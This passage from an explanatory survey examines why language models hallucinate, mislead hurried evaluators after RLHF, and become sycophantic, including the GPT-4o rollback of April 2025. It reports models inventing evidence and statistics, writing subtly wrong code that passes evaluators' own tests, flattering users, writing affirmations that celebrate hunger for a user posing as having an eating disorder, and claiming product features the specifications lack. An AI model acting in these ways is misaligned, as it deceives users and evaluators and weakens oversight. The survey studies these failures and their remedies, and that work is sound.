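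The model also lost facts it had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% after 50 passes. The harm spread to types of question not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in what it knew.

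Training on maybe-known facts gave a higher test accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6% compared with 40.5%), mainly because the model then answered more of the maybe-known test questions correctly. Since every training set used the same short format, fine-tuning must have affected how much of its existing knowledge the model could use, as well as teaching it a style.

### A habit of guessing, or confusion between similar names

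Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points, but remained stable when they left out the unknown facts.

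However, they doubt that a habit of guessing is the main cause. To test this, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were new to the model, so a general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points with the city-like names and by no more than 4 with the codes.

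The loss shrank as more of the name was replaced by code. With 10,000 new facts, it was 10.3 points for city-like names, 7.2 for names with one piece replaced, 3.8 for names with two pieces replaced, and 2.1 for pure codes. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to how models store facts. Similar names produce similar internal states, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

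This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had learned, but weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, which is about questions the model could never answer. A model might also learn to guess about codes without changing how it treats ordinary names. Gekhman and colleagues cite a more direct test from 2024, in which Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions were much like the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training data. Training a model to answer such questions with confident names would then lead it to do the same later, whether or not it lost facts it had already learned.

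Developers can reduce the loss of old facts by stopping fine-tuning early or by leaving out facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues report that the makers of Llama 3 chose fine-tuning examples to match what the model had learned in pre-training. Kaplan and colleagues propose a method for developers who want to add facts. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy, and then penalise the model for drifting from the copy's predictions as it learns the new facts. This penalty resembles the drift penalty in RLHF. The method cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well as without it.

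Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table converts their results at the early stopping point into shares of all test questions:

| Training set, half known and half unknown | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the true answers throughout | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| With "I don't know" for the unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

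The second model makes far fewer errors but also gives fewer correct answers. Whether it counts as better depends on how a test scores "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

Most tests would rank the second model lower, because they count only correct answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading is a major reason hallucinations survive fine-tuning. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in Nature in April 2026.

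Their account begins with pre-training. A model that generated only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, by checking which ones it considers probable. Generating is therefore at least as hard as sorting, and Kalai and colleagues show that, roughly,

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can tell the true date from false ones only if it has seen that birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how many others the text left out. The exact bound subtracts two terms from that 20%. Both are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model is well calibrated, meaning that statements it gives a probability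 of 70% are true about 70% of the time.

Later training could correct this by teaching the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages declining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than declining whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random from 365 days.

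"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that declining to answer may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

The same incentive arises when developers use such a score as a reward. Suppose four attempts at the mayor question produce one lucky guess, two wrong names and one "I don't know". They score 1, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.25, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and "I don't know" less likely. This happens even though the scorer detects every error, because it gives a wrong name the same score as "I don't know".

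Kalai and colleagues propose making errors cost more. A test would choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and still give 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, which does not match its own formula). An answer with 50% confidence then has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model should decline.

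| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer on Gekhman's test, the model that always answers would score −14 points per 100 questions, and the one that sometimes declines would score +14. Any penalty above about 0.2 points would reverse their ranking.

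Some school examinations have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adapt to it and no developer can complain of a hidden rule. They also recommend changing the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if a dozen better-known tests reward guessing.

### Objections to the analysis

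Some researchers think that no change in grading can remove hallucinations. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports the theoretical argument that a finite model cannot approximate every computable function, so it will always get some inputs wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can avoid giving a wrong answer even when it cannot give the right one. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

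The reply is correct, but few people would want that system. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. Developers can choose the balance between errors and unanswered questions, but they can't expect to eliminate both.

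A second objection concerns how a fact is defined. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything that the source of the training documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it says something that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 analysis defines errors separately from the training text, but its theorems assume that the text contains none, so they don't explain the common misconceptions that a model copies from it. Kalai and colleagues discuss such errors only informally, and expect them to raise the real error rate above their bound.

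It is also uncertain how much tests contribute to guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward it, but says that reward models and language models used as judges do too. These often favour long, fluent answers and mark subtle falsehoods as correct. Even if developers fixed every public test, they would still be training models against such scores. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much a change in grading would alter the models developers build, so their claim about tests rests mainly on the incentive that tests create.

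A penalty for wrong answers works as intended only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate this likelihood. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answers that are right half the time. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, it will answer and lose one point per question on average. Repeated training with the penalty could correct its confidence, but stating the penalty in a prompt may not. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

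Finally, the scoring has only three outcomes. It penalizes a wrong birthday as much as a wrong dose of medicine, and a biography with one false date as much as one with ten. "Sometime in autumn" is a more useful reply than "I don't know", but the scheme has no category for it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and defend the three outcomes as an improvement on two.

### How often models answer wrongly

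Useful tests count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because accuracy alone does not show how often a model invents an answer. SimpleQA does this with 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes an ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers and as few wrong ones as possible. The questions are hard by design, so error rates are much higher than in everyday use.

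OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models from that year:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model was much more cautious, but it was still wrong more than half the time when it answered. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, both below the 0 that a program would score by always replying "I don't know".

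Both models reason at length before they answer, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI had earlier noticed that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did, and suggested that the extra reasoning helped them recognise what they did not know. But o4-mini hardly ever declined, even though it also reasoned before answering.

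Figures for 2026 models are available from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that deducts points for wrong answers. The website Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two percentages have different bases. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. GPT-5.5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all questions, and declined or answered only in part about 6%. (The website divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gives 1.5 wrong answers for every correct one, but the true ratio is about 0.65.)

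The hallucination rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. So when Claude Opus 4.7 could not give the right answer, it usually declined to answer, while GPT-5.5 nearly always gave a wrong one. These figures are second-hand and come from a single test, and all three companies have released newer models since. They suggest that even the most capable models of the same period can differ widely from one developer to another in how often they guess.

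## Reading questions and programs judged by evaluators short of time

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience come with answer keys, so anyone can count a model's mistakes. The people whose judgements train a model usually have no key and must work out whether an answer is right, often within minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with known answers, hid the answers from the evaluators, and measured approval and correctness for the same models before and after RLHF. Evaluators approved more of the output after training, but hardly any more of it was correct.

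### Two tasks with hidden answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one of the two and argue for it. Three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit had already determined the correct answer.

The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

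Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Each first went through supervised fine-tuning on its task. Wen and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with one of these rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific reward:** a reward model fitted to people's judgements of arguments about such passages. These people had no time limit.
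- **Reading, general reward:** a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers.
- **Programming reward:** one point for a program that passed the two easiest tests, and nothing otherwise.

The programming reward, given for passing two easy tests, was meant to imitate evaluators, who in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward predicted evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49), and almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

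For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage available. Most people take about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators could search the passage but not read all of it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests.

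The evaluators were fairly good by the usual standards. The researchers trained 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, and paid more for correct verdicts. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

### More approval, more mistakes

Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Ratings above 50% counted as approval. The last row of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

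| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | Barely changed | Barely changed | Barely changed |
| Approved outputs | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

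The last row is the most informative because the problems are the same before and after, and the outputs are wrong both times. Only the way the model presented its mistakes had changed. Subtracting the row's figures from 100% gives a rough detection rate, which fell from 59% to 35% and from 53% to 30% on the reading task, and from 70% to 52% on programming. These rates overstate how many errors the evaluators caught, since "not sure" counts as a rejection.

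With the task-specific reward, 58.5% of evaluators' verdicts were wrong, a higher error rate than a coin toss would give. The rate was this high partly because "not sure" counted as an error when the output was correct.

After RLHF, evaluators on the reading task more often judged wrong answers correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that bugs are easy to miss in hard problems. The payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%, so these confidence levels are not reliable as probabilities.

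The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so these results didn't come from a few gullible evaluators. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

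### What made the mistakes convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model often undermined its wrong answers by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, or by citing irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, and the flaws in their reasoning were harder to spot. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but what it invented afterwards was more believable. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

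The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program tested it instead, and incorrect programs now tended to pass the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the earlier program passed 58% of the problem's full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test, while the later program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set.

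Arguments that contradicted themselves and programs that crashed on simple inputs earned less reward, so they became rarer. The mistakes that remained were those the reward did not penalise. These changes can happen without the model aiming to deceive people.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They used a kind of detector that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when its prompt contained a certain trigger. On the model trained with RLHF, the detector was hardly better than guessing.

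### Rewarding correctness alone

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report an experiment that replaced the imperfect rewards with perfect ones. They rewarded the reading model only for picking the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness now rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs far less often than after ordinary RLHF.

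On the reading task, the reward depended only on the answer, not on the argument for it. The model therefore picked the right answer more often without getting better at explaining why, and many evaluators said they were not sure. On the programming task, where there was no argument to read, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

So training can improve either convincingness or correctness without the other. The usual kind of reward made the models more convincing but about as accurate as before, while a reward for correctness improved their accuracy with little change in how convincing they were. A developer who chose between the two trained models by evaluators' approval would have picked the one whose accuracy had not improved.

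A right answer with a poor argument is also a problem for users. Those who can't check the answer may well reject it, because they have only the argument to go on. Training on correctness alone removes the incentive to mislead, but it doesn't reward the model for showing people why its answer is right.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard, and they took the rise in correctness under the perfect reward as a sign that their code worked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined that code, originally to build on it, and found that the reading experiments were far from standard (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

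The two reading reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument from the model in training, but not the passage. They could judge whether an argument sounded good but couldn't check it against the text. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for 86% to 88% of them.

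If a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the model can raise its score only by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They put the original model's accuracy at about 52% before RLHF and 50% afterwards, which is about what guessing between two options would give.

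They then fixed the experiment with the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again truncated the model's passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference from the original result.

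Wen and colleagues told them that the restrictions were deliberate, since a person in a hurry can't check a long passage either. That is a fair reason for giving the reward model only part of the text. But a hurried person can search the passage for a quotation, which this reward model could not do. Their reason also doesn't explain why the model answering the questions saw so little of the text. The original paper mentions neither restriction.

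The replication overturns the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves correctness on this task unchanged, at least for the general reward. It does not settle whether RLHF makes the remaining errors harder to notice, because Chandna and colleagues had no people judge the outputs. Their repaired model still answered 28% of the questions wrongly. Accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become more persuasive, as in the earlier example of crude and subtle errors. Finding out whether that happened here would require a new study with human evaluators.

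The figures for the human evaluators also still stand. They had the full passage and still fell for arguments that the model had developed to satisfy a judge without it. This is good evidence that a model rewarded by a badly informed judge can learn to mislead better-informed people who are short of time, but it doesn't show how often developers train models with such badly informed judges. Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is plausible, especially for future models, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

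They did not rerun the programming experiment, where they found milder versions of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The model could still see most problems in full, so this part of the study seems more reliable than the reading part. Its own weakness is that the reward came from two tests rather than anyone's judgement, and a model trained on people's verdicts might have learned something else.

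### Other limits of the study

Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and a stronger model would have got more of these problems right. That could make training less harmful, since more of the reward could come from correct answers and less from persuasive wrong ones. It could also make the remaining mistakes harder to find.

The time limits matter at least as much, because three minutes is very little time for a long passage. Wen and colleagues did not test how results change with more time or with more or less capable evaluators. They argue that much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained, anonymous people who spend about a minute on each judgement. But the contractors who trained InstructGPT and the better summarising models worked more carefully.

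Evaluators also judged one output at a time. In most preference tuning, evaluators compare two outputs, and seeing a correct answer next to a wrong one might have drawn their attention to where the two differed.

### Critics that point out errors

If evaluators overlook errors, another model could point them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code that ChatGPT had written. Each critique quotes passages of the code and explains what is wrong with them.

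McAleese and colleagues trained their critic with RLHF, which risked repeating the original problem, since a critic rewarded by people could learn to write critiques that merely sound expert. They reduced this risk by having contractors insert subtle bugs into working answers, describe them, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could see whether a critique had found it. When the researchers used unaltered code instead, evaluators agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics performed worse.

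Evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases when ChatGPT had made the errors by itself, and in more than 80% when contractors had planted the bugs. CriticGPT also found many more of the planted bugs than people did, although the test put it at a disadvantage. Contractors had been asked to check that an earlier critic missed each bug at least once in three tries.

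The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, five times the limit in Wen's study. McAleese and colleagues attribute the bugs the reviewers missed mainly to short reviews with few comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. Extra time alone evidently does not bring the detection rate close to 100%.

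The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless". Most of the answers containing these errors did not involve code. So evaluators were missing errors in data used to train a commercial product, as well as in experiments designed to make them miss errors.

Critics also report bugs that do not exist. Longer critiques find more real bugs but contain more invented ones and more trivial complaints. An evaluator who believes an invented bug may reject a correct answer. McAleese and colleagues let contractors edit the model's critiques. These teams found about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. The contractors mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own.

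It is less clear how well critics would catch the errors in Wen's study. People had planted most of the bugs CriticGPT was trained on, whereas Wen's errors had survived long training that rewarded whatever evaluators failed to notice. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested methods for helping evaluators on errors that mislead in this way.

### Two models on opposite sides

A critique can be wrong, so somebody has to judge it. Debate deals with this by letting the other side answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the source of Wen's reading questions, with judges who could not see the passage.

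Two copies of a model read the passage and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge then picked an answer. A program marked the quotations that matched the passage word for word, and judges were told to trust only those. For comparison, Khan and colleagues had a single adviser argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

| Help for the judge | Correct verdicts, model judges | Correct verdicts, human judges |
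|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Debate cut the human judges' error rate from 22% with one adviser to 12%. In earlier research, people who could read the passage got 89% of such questions right. Readers would probably have scored higher on the questions in this study, because Khan and colleagues chose ones on which readers without a time limit had all agreed.

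Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as models become more persuasive. They had each model write several versions of an argument and used another model to select the one most likely to convince a judge. More selection made model judges' verdicts less accurate when there was a single adviser, but more accurate when there were two debaters, because the debater with the right answer gained more from it than the opponent did.

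Wen's evaluators, like a judge with one adviser, heard a single argument for a single answer, and nobody pointed out its flaws. They also had no program to check quotations, so invented evidence could pass as real. Their error rates of 41% to 59% can't be fairly compared with the 12% under debate in Khan's study, because the two studies differ in too many ways. Khan's debaters were much stronger models, and the judges had more time. It is fairer to compare debate with Khan's own single adviser, whose quotations the program also checked. Adding the second debater raised human accuracy by ten points over that adviser.

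Reading questions suit debate unusually well. One of two answers is right, and the passage contains evidence that debaters can quote and a program can check against the text. A dispute over business strategy or the quality of an essay has no such text to quote. Khan and colleagues also only selected among arguments that the models already produced. Training models for months to win debates would push them much harder towards exploiting the judges' weaknesses, as overoptimisation does with a reward model.

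### Judges who had done the study themselves

Researchers can also look for evaluators who have plenty of time and knowledge, instead of helping those who lack them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two studies that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers from the original study, who had spent months on the same question, then graded each resulting paper.

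One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when the kind of data given to a tabular model has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers gave the paper on personas 2 points out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded no useful signal existed after trying only a few.

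Agents have had papers accepted elsewhere. One of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, and a major language-research conference accepted a paper that another system, Zochi, produced with some human help in preparing it. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, conference reviewers often have only a few hours and may not be specialists. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Nobody gave the two rejected papers to ordinary reviewers, so the experiment can't show how many of those reviewers would have been misled.

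The agents' failure also differed from the one in Wen's study. Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' records and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when experiments failed, sometimes after tests too small to justify it, and qualified the rest so heavily that the reviewers struggled to tell what they had found.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that other experts can dispute them.

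The experiment also included model-written critiques. Each agent sent its drafts to outside reviewing tools and to another copy of the model, which saw only the paper and a review form. The copy did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the research. One of the outside tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

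A reliable AI reviewer would be valuable for training because it could reward good research without taking up months of an expert's time. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether theirs was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored just as well.

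## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: rewarding what users like

Few evaluators have spent months on the question they are judging. The largest group is ordinary users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under ChatGPT's answers. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

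### Five days in April

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

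By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

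The combined model then went through three kinds of check relevant here:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Live trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and a few people's unease. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

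The live trial was a poor check on this model. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. The expert testers applied a different standard, but they had no numerical results to compare with the trial's.

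OpenAI promised to block future releases over concerns such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when live trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### Causes that OpenAI suspected

OpenAI could tell from its records what it had changed, what the tests had shown and when it had withdrawn the model, but it was less sure of the cause of the sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second gives an "early assessment" that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift.

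Neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal, or reports how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. The thumbs ratings are therefore a plausible cause, but OpenAI has not publicly separated their effect from that of other possible causes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that seem harmless separately could do this together. Suppose an honest answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and the old rewards give the honest one a lead of 1 point. Each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the RLHF optimum is:

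| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Honest answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 88% |
| One | 0.6 | 77% |
| Two | 0.2 | 60% |
| Three | −0.2 | 40% |

Training still favours honesty when only one of the changes is made. A developer who tried the changes separately and had no test for sycophancy could easily miss the problem.

### Why agreement earns a thumbs-up

Users rate an answer right after reading it, before acting on it. They often can't check it, because they asked about something they didn't know. Paid evaluators who are short of time also have trouble checking answers, but users have a personal stake as well, since the answer may concern their own opinion, poem or plan.

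Suppose a user believes that Kraków is the capital of Poland and asks the model to confirm it. If the model says yes, the user won't notice the error, because they already believe it. They will prefer the correct answer only if they like being corrected, and they may even think the correction is the mistake. Extra time to judge the answer won't help unless they use it to look up the capital.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that evaluators can favour answers that agree with a mistaken belief, even when they don't hold that belief themselves. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

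To test whether preferences could be responsible, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three kinds of reply: a correction without an explanation, a correction that explains why the user is wrong, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user. The persuasive reply was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

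The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive, sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. Detail probably accounts for some of this gap, because the bare correction gave none. The correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers without internet access compared the persuasive reply with the explained correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment leaves out the discomfort of being told one is wrong.

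Sharma and colleagues also looked at pairs of responses that Anthropic had collected people's preferences on for training. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the labels to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chances by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness raised them too.

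### What a model holds likely and what it tells a shopper

A sycophantic answer could come from a model that no longer represents the facts correctly, or from one that does but gives an answer that doesn't match them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two cases using a simulated shop, where an assistant advises a shopper on three products. The shopper wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant is given the products' specifications.

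The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature. They then compared Llama 3 8B before and after training that rewarded the shopper's satisfaction at the end of the conversation. The table shows how often the assistant said that the product had the feature:

| The specification says the feature is | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
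| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also put the question to the model as a multiple-choice item and took the probability it gave to each answer as its internal belief. Their "Bullshit Index" compares these beliefs with what the model tells the shopper:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs or, as with a consistent liar, reverse them, and near 1 if the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. Training raised it by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting what it believed likely, more than it had become confused about the products.

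Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. The shop assistant's claims followed the specifications fairly well before this training and much less well afterwards, so the degree of indifference, at least by this measure, depends on what developers reward.

The experiment is an extreme case because the shopper's immediate satisfaction was the whole reward, whereas OpenAI combined user ratings with other signals. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both shopper and judge, so none of the training feedback came from people. The probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer is also only a rough measure of belief.

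### Rating the advice after the purchase

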